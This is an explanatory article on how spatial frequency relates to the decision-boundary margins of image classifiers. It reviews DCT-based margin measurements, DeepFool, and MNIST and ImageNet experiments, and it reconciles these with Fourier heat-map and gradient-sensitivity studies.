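# Low and High Spatial Frequencies and the Decision Boundaries of Image Classifiers

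## Background: spatial frequency, decision boundaries and how margin is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes an image's pixels and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "whale" or "turtle". Most are neural networks, which learn their numerical weights from labelled examples. Since 2013 researchers have known that a very small, deliberately chosen change to an image, often one that a person would not notice, can make such a network return a different label. How small the change can be depends on its type. A faint, smooth shift of light and shade may be enough where a change in fine texture would have to be many times stronger.

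Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness varies across an image. It is low for broad shapes and shading, and high for grain and fine texture. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) measured how large a change must be, in one frequency range at a time, before a trained network changes its answer. They used MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). On MNIST and ImageNet, small low-frequency changes were enough, but high-frequency changes had to be far larger. On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller. They traced the pattern to the features the networks had learned from their training data, which makes it relevant to generalisation (getting new images right) and robustness (keeping the right answer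 when an image is noisy, blurred or tampered with).

### Images as sums of waves

A grey image of N by N pixels is a list of N² brightness values. One can also write it as a sum of N² fixed wave patterns, each multiplied by a number, its coefficient, that sets how strongly the pattern is present. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) is one way of doing this. For a single row of N pixels, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, give pattern number k as

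λ_k · cos( (2n + 1)kπ / 2N ), for pixels n = 0, 1, …, N − 1,

where k runs from 0 to N − 1 and the constant λ_k gives every pattern length 1. Pattern 0 is uniform grey. Pattern 1 goes from bright to dark once across the row, which is half a cycle, and each further step in k adds another half cycle. Multiplying a vertical pattern by a horizontal one gives the two-dimensional version. Its coefficients form a square table, with uniform grey in the top left corner and the finest checkerboard in the bottom right.

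The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) does the same with complex waves, in effect pairs of sines and cosines. A full cycle needs at least one bright and one dark pixel, so an image N pixels wide can hold at most N/2 cycles: 14 for MNIST at 28 pixels, 16 for CIFAR-10 at 32, and 112 for ImageNet at the usual 224. (The DCT stops half a cycle short of this, at 13.5, 15.5 and 111.5.) "High frequency" is therefore relative to the size of the image. Fourteen cycles per image is the highest frequency possible in MNIST but only an eighth of the maximum in ImageNet.

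The DCT is the more convenient of the two for measuring distances. Its coefficients are real numbers, so any frequency band (a set of neighbouring frequencies) spans a subspace of the space of images. Modas (2022) gives this as one reason for choosing the DCT in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, a doctoral thesis that includes the 2020 work. The other reason is that the DCT closely approximates the transform that makes an image's coefficients statistically uncorrelated.

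The DCT patterns are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, so an image's energy, which is the sum of its squared pixel values, also equals the sum of its squared coefficients. A change to an image therefore has the same Euclidean length whether it is computed from pixels or coefficients, and low- and high-frequency changes of equal length have equal energy.

Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, because neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface and have similar brightness. As a rule of thumb, the energy of a wave falls with the square of its frequency. If that held exactly for a 224 × 224-pixel photograph, half of the energy, excluding the average brightness, would lie below about 11 cycles per image, in fewer than 1 per cent of the coefficients. Frequencies with little energy can still carry information about the class, because even a faint pattern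 can distinguish two classes if it appears reliably in one and not the other.

### Boundaries and margins

Let x be an image, written as a list of D numbers. D is 784 for MNIST and 150,528 for a 224-pixel colour photograph. The network computes one score per class, f_1(x), f_2(x) and so on, and the classifier F returns the class with the highest score:

F(x) = argmax_k f_k(x).

The decision boundary between classes k and ℓ is the set of inputs where their scores tie, f_k(x) − f_ℓ(x) = 0. Now pick a subspace S, for instance a frequency band. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues define the minimal adversarial perturbation of x in S as

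δ_S(x) = argmin ‖δ‖ over all δ in S with F(x + δ) ≠ F(x),

that is, the shortest change within S that alters the answer. "Adversarial" means that the change is the most effective one available, as opposed to a random one. The length ‖δ_S(x)‖ is the margin of x in S. When the margin in some directions is very large, the classifier is invariant along them: changes there leave the answer as it was. This is a matter of degree, since a trained network almost never ignores a direction completely.

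Lengths are in units of brightness, with 0 for black and 1 for white. Raising all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 is a change of length 2.8. The altered pixel values may fall outside the range 0 to 1, because the aim was to find the distance to the boundary, not to make a plausible picture. The greatest distance between two valid MNIST images is 28, for example from all black to all white, so any MNIST margin above 28 is the distance to an input with pixel values outside 0 to 1.

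Changes limited by Euclidean length also have the practical advantage of staying strictly within the chosen frequency band. Many attacks instead cap the change at each pixel, and their update step keeps only the sign of each pixel's change. Maiya and colleagues point out that taking signs moves some low-frequency content into high frequencies, so these changes do not strictly stay within the band.

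For any classifier, linear or not, the margin within a subspace S is never smaller than the unrestricted margin. Every change allowed within S is also allowed without the restriction, so removing the restriction can't make the shortest change longer. For the same reason, widening a band can never raise its margin.

### A linear example

For a linear classifier one can work out the margin exactly. Suppose there are two classes and a single score w·x, the sum of the image's coefficients each multiplied by a weight, and the answer depends on whether the score is positive or negative. A change δ shifts the score by w·δ. If δ has to stay in S, then only the part of w that lies in S has any effect. Call that part P_S w, the projection of w onto S. The most efficient change points straight along it, in whichever direction brings the score towards zero, and has to cancel the whole score. Hence

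margin in S = |w·x| / ‖P_S w‖.

Suppose an image has a score of 2, with a weight of 1 on one low frequency and 0.05 on one high frequency. The margin is 2/1 = 2 at the low frequency and 2/0.05 = 40 at the high frequency, which is twenty times as large.

Now suppose there are 100 such high frequencies, each with weight 0.05, and a change can use all of them together. The projected weight has length √(100 × 0.05²) = 0.5, so the margin in the band is 2/0.5 = 4. The change moves each coefficient by only 0.4, but the small effects add up. The classifier's weight on each frequency is the same as before, and the margin has fallen from 40 to 4 only because the band is wider. Margins in bands of unequal size are therefore not directly comparable.

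With no restriction, the weight vector has length √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.12 and the margin is about 1.79, which is necessarily smaller than both 2 and 4. In a linear classifier, if perpendicular bands together make up the whole space, their values of 1/margin² add up to 1/margin² for the whole space (here 1/4 + 1/16 = 1/3.2, and √3.2 ≈ 1.79). The band with the smallest margin contributes the most to this sum.

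The same effect of subspace size appears in measurements. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) on artificial data with 100 numbers per example, where one direction separated the classes and the other 99 contained only noise. The median margin was 38.3 in the subspace of all 99 noise directions and 193 in a subspace of just three of them. *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) focuses on this dependence on dimension, with attention to attackers who can alter only part of an input.

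### How DeepFool estimates a margin

A deep network's scores are not linear in the pixels, and there is no formula for its margin. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an algorithm that treats the network as linear for one short step at a time. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used a version that keeps every step inside a chosen subspace.

It starts from the image x, which the network puts in class c. For each rival class k it computes the gap between the two scores, f_k − f_c, which is negative as long as c is ahead, and the gradient g of that gap, which is the direction in pixel space along which the gap closes fastest. This is the linearising step: near the current input, the network behaves roughly like a linear classifier with weights g. Next comes the projection, which discards the part of g outside S and leaves P_S g. The linear formula then gives an estimated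 distance to each rival's boundary, |gap| / ‖P_S g‖. The algorithm picks the nearest and moves there with the step

r = |gap| · P_S g / ‖P_S g‖².

If the network still returns class c at the new point, because its scores curved away from the linear estimate, the algorithm computes new gradients there and takes another step. It stops when the label changes. The perturbation is the sum of all the steps, and its length is the estimated margin. Because the steps tend to converge onto the boundary, the original algorithm lengthens the perturbation by 2 per cent at the end to move the point past it.

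The linear estimate can overshoot the boundary, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the lead of class c along some direction is 4 − t², starting from t = 1. The boundary is at t = 2, a distance of 1. But the lead at the start is 3 and the slope is −2, so the linear estimate puts the boundary 1.5 away. The step lands at t = 2.5, where the algorithm stops because the label has changed, and the distance it returns is 50% too large. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues can add a binary search back along the same direction, which would recover the distance of 1. This search would still miss a closer boundary point in a different direction.

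The estimate is an upper bound, because any change that alters the label is at least as long as the shortest one, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that the method is not guaranteed to find the shortest. Their tests suggest that it usually gets close. On LeNet, a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, the changes it found averaged 0.20 times the length of the image, compared with 0.25 for a much slower optimisation method and 1.0 for the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step.

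Those tests did not restrict frequency, so they don't rule out that DeepFool works badly at high frequencies, where its failures would look exactly like large margins. One of the reviewers whose reports the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper asked whether the approximation error itself might depend on how informative a direction is. Modas answers that attacks that take more computation generally find very similar perturbations. Repeating the MNIST measurement with plain gradient descent inside the same bands gave slightly smaller margins and the same relative differences between bands. This is decent evidence for MNIST, though it covers only one network.

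### Blocks along the diagonal

To measure how the margin changes with frequency, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues slide a K × K window down the diagonal of the DCT table. The window starts in the top left corner, at the lowest frequencies, and moves T places down and T places to the right at each step until it reaches the bottom right corner. Each position defines one subspace. They run DeepFool in each subspace for several hundred test images, then plot the median margin and the spread against the window's position.

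| Dataset | Image width (pixels) | Window side K | Step T | Positions on the diagonal | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 | 8 | 1 | 21 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 8 | 2 | 13 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet | 224 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 500 |

All windows for a given dataset have the same size, which avoids the problem in the linear example. The windows overlap on the two smaller datasets but not on ImageNet. Neighbouring MNIST windows share 49 of their 64 frequencies, so part of the smoothness of an MNIST curve comes from this overlap.

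The published description is inconsistent. The text describes K by K blocks, but the formula beneath it runs over a single index k and includes only the patterns (jT + k, jT + k), which are the K diagonal entries of the block rather than all K² entries. The paper almost certainly means the full block. The supplement also describes K by K blocks, the caption of the paper's opening illustration refers to 8 by 8 subspaces from the corners of the table, and a second set of measurements moves the same blocks over a grid that includes off-diagonal positions. Modas's thesis repeats both the wording and the formula, so it does not resolve the inconsistency. The difference would affect the absolute margins more than the shape of the curve. If all the weights in a block were about equal, using only its diagonal would make margins √K times as large, or about 2.8 times on MNIST and 4 times on ImageNet.

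A diagonal window also covers only patterns whose horizontal and vertical frequencies are similar. Fine vertical stripes, for example, vary quickly from left to right and not at all from top to bottom, so they lie far off the table's diagonal. On ImageNet, the 14 windows together cover one fourteenth of all the frequencies, which is why the grid measurements matter. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found a similar trend from low to high frequencies in the grid measurements.

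### Why a random basis hides the pattern

The result depends on the choice of the DCT. Suppose we replaced the wave patterns with D random perpendicular directions and measured margins in blocks of those. With S now denoting the number of dimensions, a random subspace captures about √(S/D) of the length of any fixed weight vector. In a linear classifier, the margin is inversely proportional to the captured length, so it would be about √(D/S) times the unrestricted minimum for any random subspace. For the window sizes in the table, this is roughly 3.5 times the minimum on MNIST, 4 times on CIFAR-10 and 14 times on ImageNet, at every position. The curve would be flat even if the classifier used some frequencies much more than others.

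Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues and Modas both print the factor as √(S/D), but this is inverted. √(S/D) is always below 1, which would make the margin in a subspace smaller than the minimum margin, and that is impossible. The logistic regression experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues fits the inverse, √(D/S), which is about 5.8 for D = 100 and S = 3. The median margin was 2.49 along the informative direction, which is practically the minimum, and 12.08 in a random three-dimensional subspace, a ratio of 4.9. Some departure from 5.8 is expected with only one random draw.

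Measuring margin in a random subspace can hide large differences between directions. A neural network trained on the same artificial data had a median margin of 2.5 along the informative direction and 102 in three pure noise directions. In three random directions it was 27.9, because these inevitably pick up a little of the informative one. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues repeated the sliding-window measurement on real images in a random basis, for a LeNet on MNIST and a DenseNet-121 (a much deeper convolutional network) on CIFAR-10, and found margins of the same order in every window.

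So when a DCT curve rises steeply, the network's sensitivity is at least roughly aligned with spatial frequency. Modas expects that a basis better matched to the learned features would show an even sharper jump from small to large margins, but nobody can construct one without already knowing those features. A flat DCT curve is harder to interpret. The network may be using every frequency, or it may be using a few patterns that each mix low and high frequencies, and the DCT would blur those patterns much as a random basis does.

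### The frequency of an image and the frequency of a function

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Frequency in this sense describes how quickly the network's output changes as the input moves through the space of all images. Spatial frequency instead describes how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next within a single image, so spectral bias does not by itself explain small margins at low spatial frequencies.

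How rapidly a classifier varies as a function of its input can be completely unrelated to the spatial frequencies it uses. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights in the form of a fine checkerboard. This function is linear, so it varies about as slowly as a function can without being constant, but it depends only on the highest spatial frequency. Its margin is finite at that frequency and infinite at every other. A second classifier might use only average brightness, dividing the scale from black to white into a hundred thin slices and labelling alternate slices "A" and "B". It depends only on the lowest spatial frequency, but it oscillates very rapidly as a function of its input.

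Relating the frequency of a learned function to spatial frequency in images requires an extra assumption about the data. High-frequency coefficients in natural images are small, so two classes that differ only in those coefficients usually lie close together in image space, and a function that separates them has to change over a short distance. Spectral bias could then favour low spatial frequencies indirectly, because differences between classes can be larger there. If this plausible explanation for natural images is right, moving the large differences to high spatial frequencies should move the small margins there too.

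## MNIST: far boundaries at high frequencies that still carry information

MNIST has the simplest images of the three datasets, and margins on it differ greatly between low and high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST and measured each network's margins in the 21 diagonal windows. LeNet classified 99.35% of the test digits correctly, and ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network with 18 layers, classified 99.53% correctly.

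For both networks, the median margin is small in the low-frequency windows and large in the high-frequency ones. The paper gives these margins only as plots, with individual images as shaded points around the median line, so the values here are approximate and there are no percentiles. The largest medians are around 50, more than five times the length of a typical MNIST digit, which is about 9 in the same units. They are also well beyond the limit of 28 for valid images, so if DeepFool's estimates are close, no change within such a band can alter the network's answer for a typical digit without pushing some pixels below black or above white.

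The shape of the curve hardly depends on which images or blocks one measures. Training and test images give very similar margins, even though training acts only on the training images and could have pushed the boundary away from those in particular. The margins also rose from low to high frequencies in the grid measurements, which for MNIST used 500 images and 49 block positions (42 of them off the diagonal).

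Two networks are a small sample, but *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) reports a simpler test on more architectures. Tsuzuku and Sato added the same wave to every image, changing no pixel by more than 30/255 (about 0.12), and counted how many answers changed. For each network, they chose the frequency that changed the most answers. On MNIST, the wave changed 0.4% of answers for LeNet, and 0.1% and 0.2% for two deeper convolutional networks, VGG and DenseNet. For WideResNet, a relative of ResNet-18 with wider layers, it changed 90.2%, and even random noise with the same limit per pixel changed 55.8%.

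The first three results are consistent with large high-frequency margins, since such a wave has a length of only about 2 or 3. They are weaker evidence about low frequencies, where a fixed wave can easily miss the short change that DeepFool would find. The WideResNet result is harder to reconcile with the margin curves. Random noise has equal energy in every DCT coefficient on average, and most coefficients belong to fairly high frequencies, so this network may well have had near boundaries there. But the attack also clips pixels to the valid range. On MNIST's black background, clipping removes the dark half of each wave and leaves a slight overall brightening, which is a low-frequency change. Band-by-band margins for WideResNet would be needed to determine which frequencies were responsible. Without them, the agreement between LeNet and ResNet-18 doesn't show that every accurate MNIST network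 has the same curve.

### Training on part of the spectrum

A large margin in a frequency band shows that the network responds weakly to that band, but not whether the band contains information useful for classification. One way to test this is to remove some frequencies from the training images and see how well a new network learns from the rest.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues first kept only the lowest 14 × 14 of each digit's 784 DCT components, or a quarter of them. Training on these low-pass images did not reduce test accuracy. They report this in a footnote without giving the score, but the result addresses a NeurIPS reviewer's question about low-pass training on datasets other than CIFAR-10.

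They then did the opposite and removed those 14 × 14 components. The cut lies at 7 cycles per image, where one full wave is four pixels long, so the broad shape of the digit disappears. Networks trained from scratch on these high-pass images still did very well. Each network also took a test on the kind of image it had not seen in training:

| Training images | Network | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on high-pass digits |
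|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | LeNet | 99.35% | 44.09% |
| Ordinary | ResNet-18 | 99.53% | 15.73% |
| High-pass | LeNet | 96.35% | 98.65% |
| High-pass | ResNet-18 | 88.38% | 98.71% |

The ResNet-18 trained on high-pass digits makes about 130 errors on 10,000 of them. The standard ResNet-18 makes about 8,400 errors on the same images, and random guessing would make 9,000. So the high frequencies contain information that this architecture can learn to use with the usual training method, but the standard network fails to recognise digits from it.

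This failure alone would not prove that the standard network makes no use of high frequencies. Deleting the low frequencies is itself a very large low-frequency change, the kind that alters these networks' answers. A network that used some high-frequency information could still give the wrong answer because this change had a larger effect. The conclusion needs both measurements, which show that high-frequency changes must be enormous to alter the answer and that high-frequency content alone is not enough to produce the right one.

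LeNet's 44% accuracy on high-pass digits is well above chance, so it gets some information from the higher frequencies. Its margin curve has the same general shape as ResNet-18's, but it recognises almost three times as many of these digits. So networks with similar margin curves can differ considerably in how well they classify high-pass images, and whether a frequency is "unused" is a matter of degree, as invariance is.

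In the reverse test, the networks trained on high-pass images classified 88.38% (ResNet-18) and 96.35% (LeNet) of ordinary digits correctly, even though ordinary digits consist mostly of low-frequency content, which these networks had never seen. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain a similar asymmetry on CIFAR-10, and the same explanation applies here. If the training images have no energy in a band, the network tends to extend its boundaries uniformly across that band, so adding content there later rarely changes the classification. A standard network, however, has nearby boundaries at low frequencies, so removing the low frequencies moves most images across one.

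Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that the ResNet-18 trained on high-pass images has larger margins at low frequencies than the standard network, and that it uses the high frequencies the standard network did not. But the vertical axis of its margin plot is marked at 0 and 5, whereas the standard network's is marked at 0 and 50, so the new network's median margins are in single figures across the whole diagonal. Its invariance to low frequencies is therefore much weaker than the standard network's invariance to high ones, which is consistent with the ten points of accuracy it loses when the low frequencies are restored.

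One reason may be that convolutional networks use small filters. Tsuzuku and Sato trained single layers of 3 × 3 filters to respond as strongly as possible to one frequency, and found that the layers also responded to neighbouring frequencies. Building a network from such layers would make it hard for the network to be sensitive just above 7 cycles but insensitive just below.

The high-pass images keep 588 components, of which only 196 have a high frequency in both directions. The other 392 combine a high frequency in one direction with a low one in the other, as a thin horizontal stroke does. The 98.7% accuracy therefore doesn't show that the finest detail of a digit is enough to recognise it, because most of the useful information could lie just above the cut or in the mixed components. The best evidence that the diagonal windows carry useful information is that the network trained on high-pass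 images has single-figure margins even at the highest frequencies, where the standard network's boundaries are far away.

### What "non-discriminative" can mean

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that training produces classifiers that are "invariant along non-discriminative directions of the dataset". This can be read as saying that the margin will be large along any direction that carries no information about the class. The high-pass experiment supports that claim at least qualitatively, since the low-frequency margins grew once the low frequencies were removed.

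On MNIST, a direction with a large margin can still carry information. Standard networks have their largest margins at high frequencies, yet those frequencies support an accuracy of nearly 99%. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues write that discriminative information might exist at high frequencies without the network exploiting it. Their own high-pass result shows that this information does exist, at least in the components outside the lowest 14 × 14. Modas repeats the original remark, with its "might", in his thesis two years later.

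Part of the problem is the word "discriminative". A preprint of the paper defines the discriminative directions near a point on the boundary as the smallest set, built from differences between training images of the two classes, within which the margin is much smaller than outside it. Under this definition, any direction with a large margin is non-discriminative, whatever information it carries, so the summary is true almost by definition. But if "discriminative" has its ordinary meaning of carrying information about the class, the summary is wrong about MNIST's high frequencies.

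A reading between the two, that the high frequencies are informative but redundant, is fairer to the wording. Low-pass training doesn't reduce accuracy, so once a network has the low frequencies, the high ones add nothing that the test can detect. But the low frequencies are almost as redundant, since a network that has only the high-pass components loses just 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points. Redundancy can therefore explain why a network needs only one part of the spectrum, but not why standard networks rely on the low part.

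### Why the low frequencies win

The size of the differences between classes is a plausible reason. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Optimization of Incoherent Imaging for Classification Under Detector-Limited Readout*, measured these differences on the MNIST training images without a classifier. They averaged the images of each digit, took the Fourier transform of the averages, and computed how much the transforms differ between digits at each frequency. They also computed how much individual images vary around their class average at each frequency. The differences between digits are mostly at low frequencies, while much of the variation within a digit is at higher ones.

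This is compatible with the 98.7% from high-pass training, because class averages miss much of the fine detail. At 7 cycles per image, moving a stroke by two pixels turns the wave upside down. People write the same digit in slightly different places, so these waves largely cancel in the average even if every image contains a clear pattern. A nonlinear network can recognise the pattern in either position. Wang and colleagues' measurement shows where the large, consistent differences are, but reveals little about how much information is available in total.

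A small calculation shows that size alone can produce a large margin. Suppose that every image of class A has the value 3 on one low frequency and 0.3 on one high frequency, and every image of class B has −3 and −0.3. Either number identifies the class without error. Now train a linear classifier with one step of gradient descent, starting from zero. (Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues analyse the same kind of classifier in their supplement.) Its weights come out proportional to the class differences, 3 and 0.3, and the score of a class A image is 3² + 0.3² = 9.09 on that scale. By the margin formula for linear classifiers,

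margin at the low frequency = 9.09 / 3 ≈ 3,
margin at the high frequency = 9.09 / 0.3 ≈ 30.

Although the two frequencies are equally informative, their margins differ by a factor of ten because the difference between the classes is ten times smaller at the high frequency. By the same reasoning, swapping the low and high frequencies of the digits before training should reverse the curve, and it does.

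The example also shows that size alone is not a full explanation. If we set the low frequency to zero, the score is still 0.09, which is positive, so this classifier still gives the right answer, while the standard ResNet-18 mostly fails without low frequencies. Noise could explain some of the difference, since it would easily outweigh a score as small as 0.09, but deep networks also appear to drop redundant evidence more thoroughly than the linear example suggests.

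Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with images that each joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired 0s with cars, and the other paired 1s with trucks. The photographs alone were enough for 95.4% accuracy, yet all the networks they trained relied entirely on the digit. In artificial data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each fully predictive, scrambling the complex features did not change the network's performance. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) offers a mechanism for two-layer networks: if the simple features are enough to classify the whole training set, training can make the network "forget" the others.

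The parallel with MNIST's frequencies is only partial. A photograph of a truck is much harder to learn than a handwritten 1, whereas high-pass digits are barely harder than ordinary ones, since the same training recipe reaches 98.7% accuracy on them. Simplicity, in the sense of ease of learning, therefore seems a weaker explanation for MNIST than the size of the class differences. In both cases, though, a network can be invariant to a feature that predicts the class almost perfectly.

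Shah and colleagues could not get networks to respond to the photograph by making them larger, adding regularisation (penalties that discourage complicated solutions), training them adversarially or combining several of them. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports networks that do respond to it, obtained on the same joined images with a method that singles out a network's top-ranked features.

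## ImageNet: band-by-band margins and the measurements that seem to disagree

ImageNet photographs are eight times as wide as MNIST digits and have far more fine detail, but margins on them follow the same trend. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the margins of three pretrained convolutional networks from the software library PyTorch. VGG-16 classifies 71.6% of test photographs correctly, ResNet-50 76.2% and DenseNet-121 74.7%.

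The first of the 14 diagonal DCT blocks covers 0 to 7.5 cycles per image in each direction, the fourth covers 24 to 31.5, and the last covers 104 to 111.5. For all three networks, the median margin was small in the low-frequency blocks and large in the high-frequency ones, and it was nearly the same for training and test photographs. The grid measurements showed a similar trend, using 250 photographs and 64 blocks, 56 of them off the diagonal.

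The paper opens with a simpler illustration comparing two 8 × 8 blocks from opposite corners of the table, one covering 0 to 3.5 cycles and the other 108 to 111.5. A small change in the low-frequency block was enough to change ResNet-50's prediction, but the high-frequency block required a much larger one. That distance was well above 3, the largest change used in adversarial training on ImageNet.

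Relative to the length of the images, these margins are much smaller than those on MNIST. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues plot the ResNet-50 margins on an axis marked at 0 and 20, so the largest are somewhere in the tens. A uniformly mid-grey photograph has a length of 194, so a change of length 20 is about a tenth as long. Spread evenly, that change would shift each value by about 0.05. On MNIST, the largest median margins were more than five times the length of a digit image.

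The small blocks also inflate the ImageNet margins. In a linear classifier, a random subspace of that size would inflate the margin by a factor of about 14. ImageNet networks are clearly less sensitive to high frequencies than to low ones, but calling them "invariant" to high frequencies is a strong claim.

### The Fourier heat map

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, had reported what looks like the opposite result a year earlier. They added one wave at a time to the images and counted the errors. For each pair of horizontal and vertical frequencies (i, j), let U_ij be the wave with those frequencies, scaled to length 1. The altered image is

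x + r · v · U_ij,

where v sets the length of the change and r is +1 or −1 at random. On colour images they altered each channel independently. The error rate at each (i, j) becomes one point on a chart, the Fourier heat map, with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

The ImageNet experiment used the entire validation set, with v set to 15.7. If 15.7 is the length of the change in each of the three colour channels, as the definition suggests, the change across all three has a length of about 27. Brightness in each channel then rises and falls by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

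The standard ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to these waves at all but the lowest frequencies. Some of them cut its accuracy from 76% to below 30%. With v raised to 24, some waves cut accuracy to below 10%, even though the subjects of the photographs were still recognisable.

### How far the two results conflict

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found the nearest decision boundaries at low frequencies, but the heat map shows that the network is most robust at the lowest frequencies. Comparing the frequency ranges resolves much of this conflict.

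The ImageNet map at this noise level covers only the central 63 × 63 frequencies, or 8% of all the waves. It stops at 31 cycles per image out of a possible 112, which corresponds to roughly the first four of the 14 DCT blocks. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019), which applied the same method with the same noise level, explains the focus on lower frequencies in ImageNet by saying they are "more visually salient". On this map, "all but the lowest frequencies" therefore still means frequencies in the lower part of the full spectrum. The map contains no evidence about the high-frequency blocks, where Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found the large margins.

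The measurements still disagree within the first four blocks, because error on the map rises away from the centre while the DCT margins are smallest at the lowest frequencies. But a margin depends on the most effective change in a block, whereas each point on the map shows the effect of one arbitrary wave of fixed size. If a wave of length 27 changes the answer, the margin in any band that contains the wave is at most 27. If it does not, some other mixture of waves in the same band may still change the answer at a fraction of that length. The network can therefore have low error on the map at the lowest frequencies and still have very near boundaries there.

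The two methods can even rank a pair of bands in opposite orders. Take a linear classifier, an image with a score of 4, and two bands of 256 frequencies each. In the lower band, 16 frequencies have a weight of 1 and the other 240 have no weight. In the higher band, every frequency has a weight of 0.2. The projected weights have lengths of 4 and 3.2, so

margin in the lower band = 4 / 4 = 1,
margin in the higher band = 4 / 3.2 = 1.25.

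The lower band has the nearer boundary, but it would look far more robust on a heat map made by adding single waves of length 25 with a random sign. In the lower band, only 16 of the 256 waves have any effect, and only with the right sign, so about 3% of trials change the answer. In the higher band, every wave shifts the score by 5, which is enough whenever the sign is right, so half of the trials change the answer.

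Something similar is plausible for ImageNet's lowest frequencies. Photographs differ a great deal in overall brightness and shading, so training should teach a network to tolerate the slowest waves. But the first DCT block extends up to 7.5 cycles, and DeepFool can concentrate on whichever waves in it work best for each photograph. This seems consistent with Yin and colleagues' prediction, made about a CIFAR-10 network, that an adversarial search at low frequencies would find errors easily.

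A worst-case experiment on ImageNet fits this explanation. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) searched for adversarial changes to 1,000 images, each 299 pixels wide, using only low, only middle, only high or only randomly chosen DCT components. The four sets had equal numbers of components at each size tested, from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256. In untargeted attacks, where any wrong answer counted as success, no pixel could change by more than 16/255.

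Against NASNet, one of the most accurate networks of the time, low-frequency changes succeeded more often than changes in any of the other three sets. As expected, changes with no frequency restriction succeeded even more often. Sharma and colleagues capped the change per pixel rather than its Euclidean length, so the result doesn't test the margins directly. But it shows that low-frequency changes can be more effective than middle-frequency ones when the attacker is free to choose the best mixture within each set.

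### Maps of the whole spectrum

Yin and colleagues also published an ImageNet map of all 224 × 224 frequencies, with v set to 40. The error is at least 95% over a large area around the centre. Noise this strong saturates the error there, so the map cannot show which of those frequencies matter most. The description implies that the error falls below 95% farther out.

Tsuzuku and Sato mapped sensitivity across the whole frequency spectrum on ImageNet, using weaker waves that changed no value by more than 20/255. Such a wave has an L2 length of about 21 before clipping, comparable to the noise on the cropped map. They tested ResNet-50, DenseNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They counted how often each network changed its answer on one small batch of images per frequency. The networks were relatively robust to high frequencies, sensitive to low ones, and most sensitive to middle ones.

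This is the best available evidence for reconciling the two results. Sensitivity to single waves rises with frequency over the range that Yin and colleagues' crop covers, then falls at the high frequencies where the DCT margins are large. The evidence is weaker for the margins themselves, because a wave that doesn't change the classifier's answer sets no lower limit on the distance to the boundary.

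Tsuzuku and Sato then ran the single-wave test they also used on MNIST, this time choosing one frequency for all four networks. The table shows the share of answers that changed, and the column headings give the maximum change per value.

| Network | Random noise, 20/255 | One wave, 10/255 | One wave, 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 14.9% | 34.6% | 62.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.1% | 38.7% | 68.5% |
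| VGG-16 | 19.7% | 49.7% | 76.3% |
| DenseNet | 16.7% | 36.8% | 63.5% |

Even at half the amplitude, the wave changed more than twice as many answers as random noise. About 92% of the noise's energy lies outside the range of the cropped heat map. A gap this large means sensitivity varies a lot between frequencies, although a wave chosen for its effect was bound to beat the average.

The same tendency appears in universal perturbations, which are single changes optimised to alter a network's predictions on as many images as possible. Tsuzuku and Sato computed the Fourier transforms of existing universal perturbations for six ImageNet networks. Compared with random noise and ordinary photographs, the perturbations had their energy concentrated in much the same frequencies as the sensitive region of the map. Nobody had restricted the perturbations to any frequency band, so this concentration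 must have come from the optimisation itself.

### Sensitivity measured from gradients

One can also measure sensitivity without adding noise. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, computed the gradient of the loss (the quantity that training reduces) with respect to the pixels, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. They averaged this gradient over the colour channels and took its DFT. Because the DFT, suitably scaled, preserves lengths and angles, the result is the gradient with respect to the coefficient of each wave.

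They then squared the size of each component and added up the squares on rings of equal spatial frequency, ignoring the direction of the wave. The sensitivity at frequency k is the ring's share of the total:

P_k = (sum of squares on ring k) / (sum of squares over all waves except uniform brightness).

On average over 1,000 validation images, standard ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, and most sensitive to those in the middle. Sensitivity tapered off at high frequencies in several networks, including ResNet-18. InceptionV3 was more sensitive to low frequencies than the other networks.

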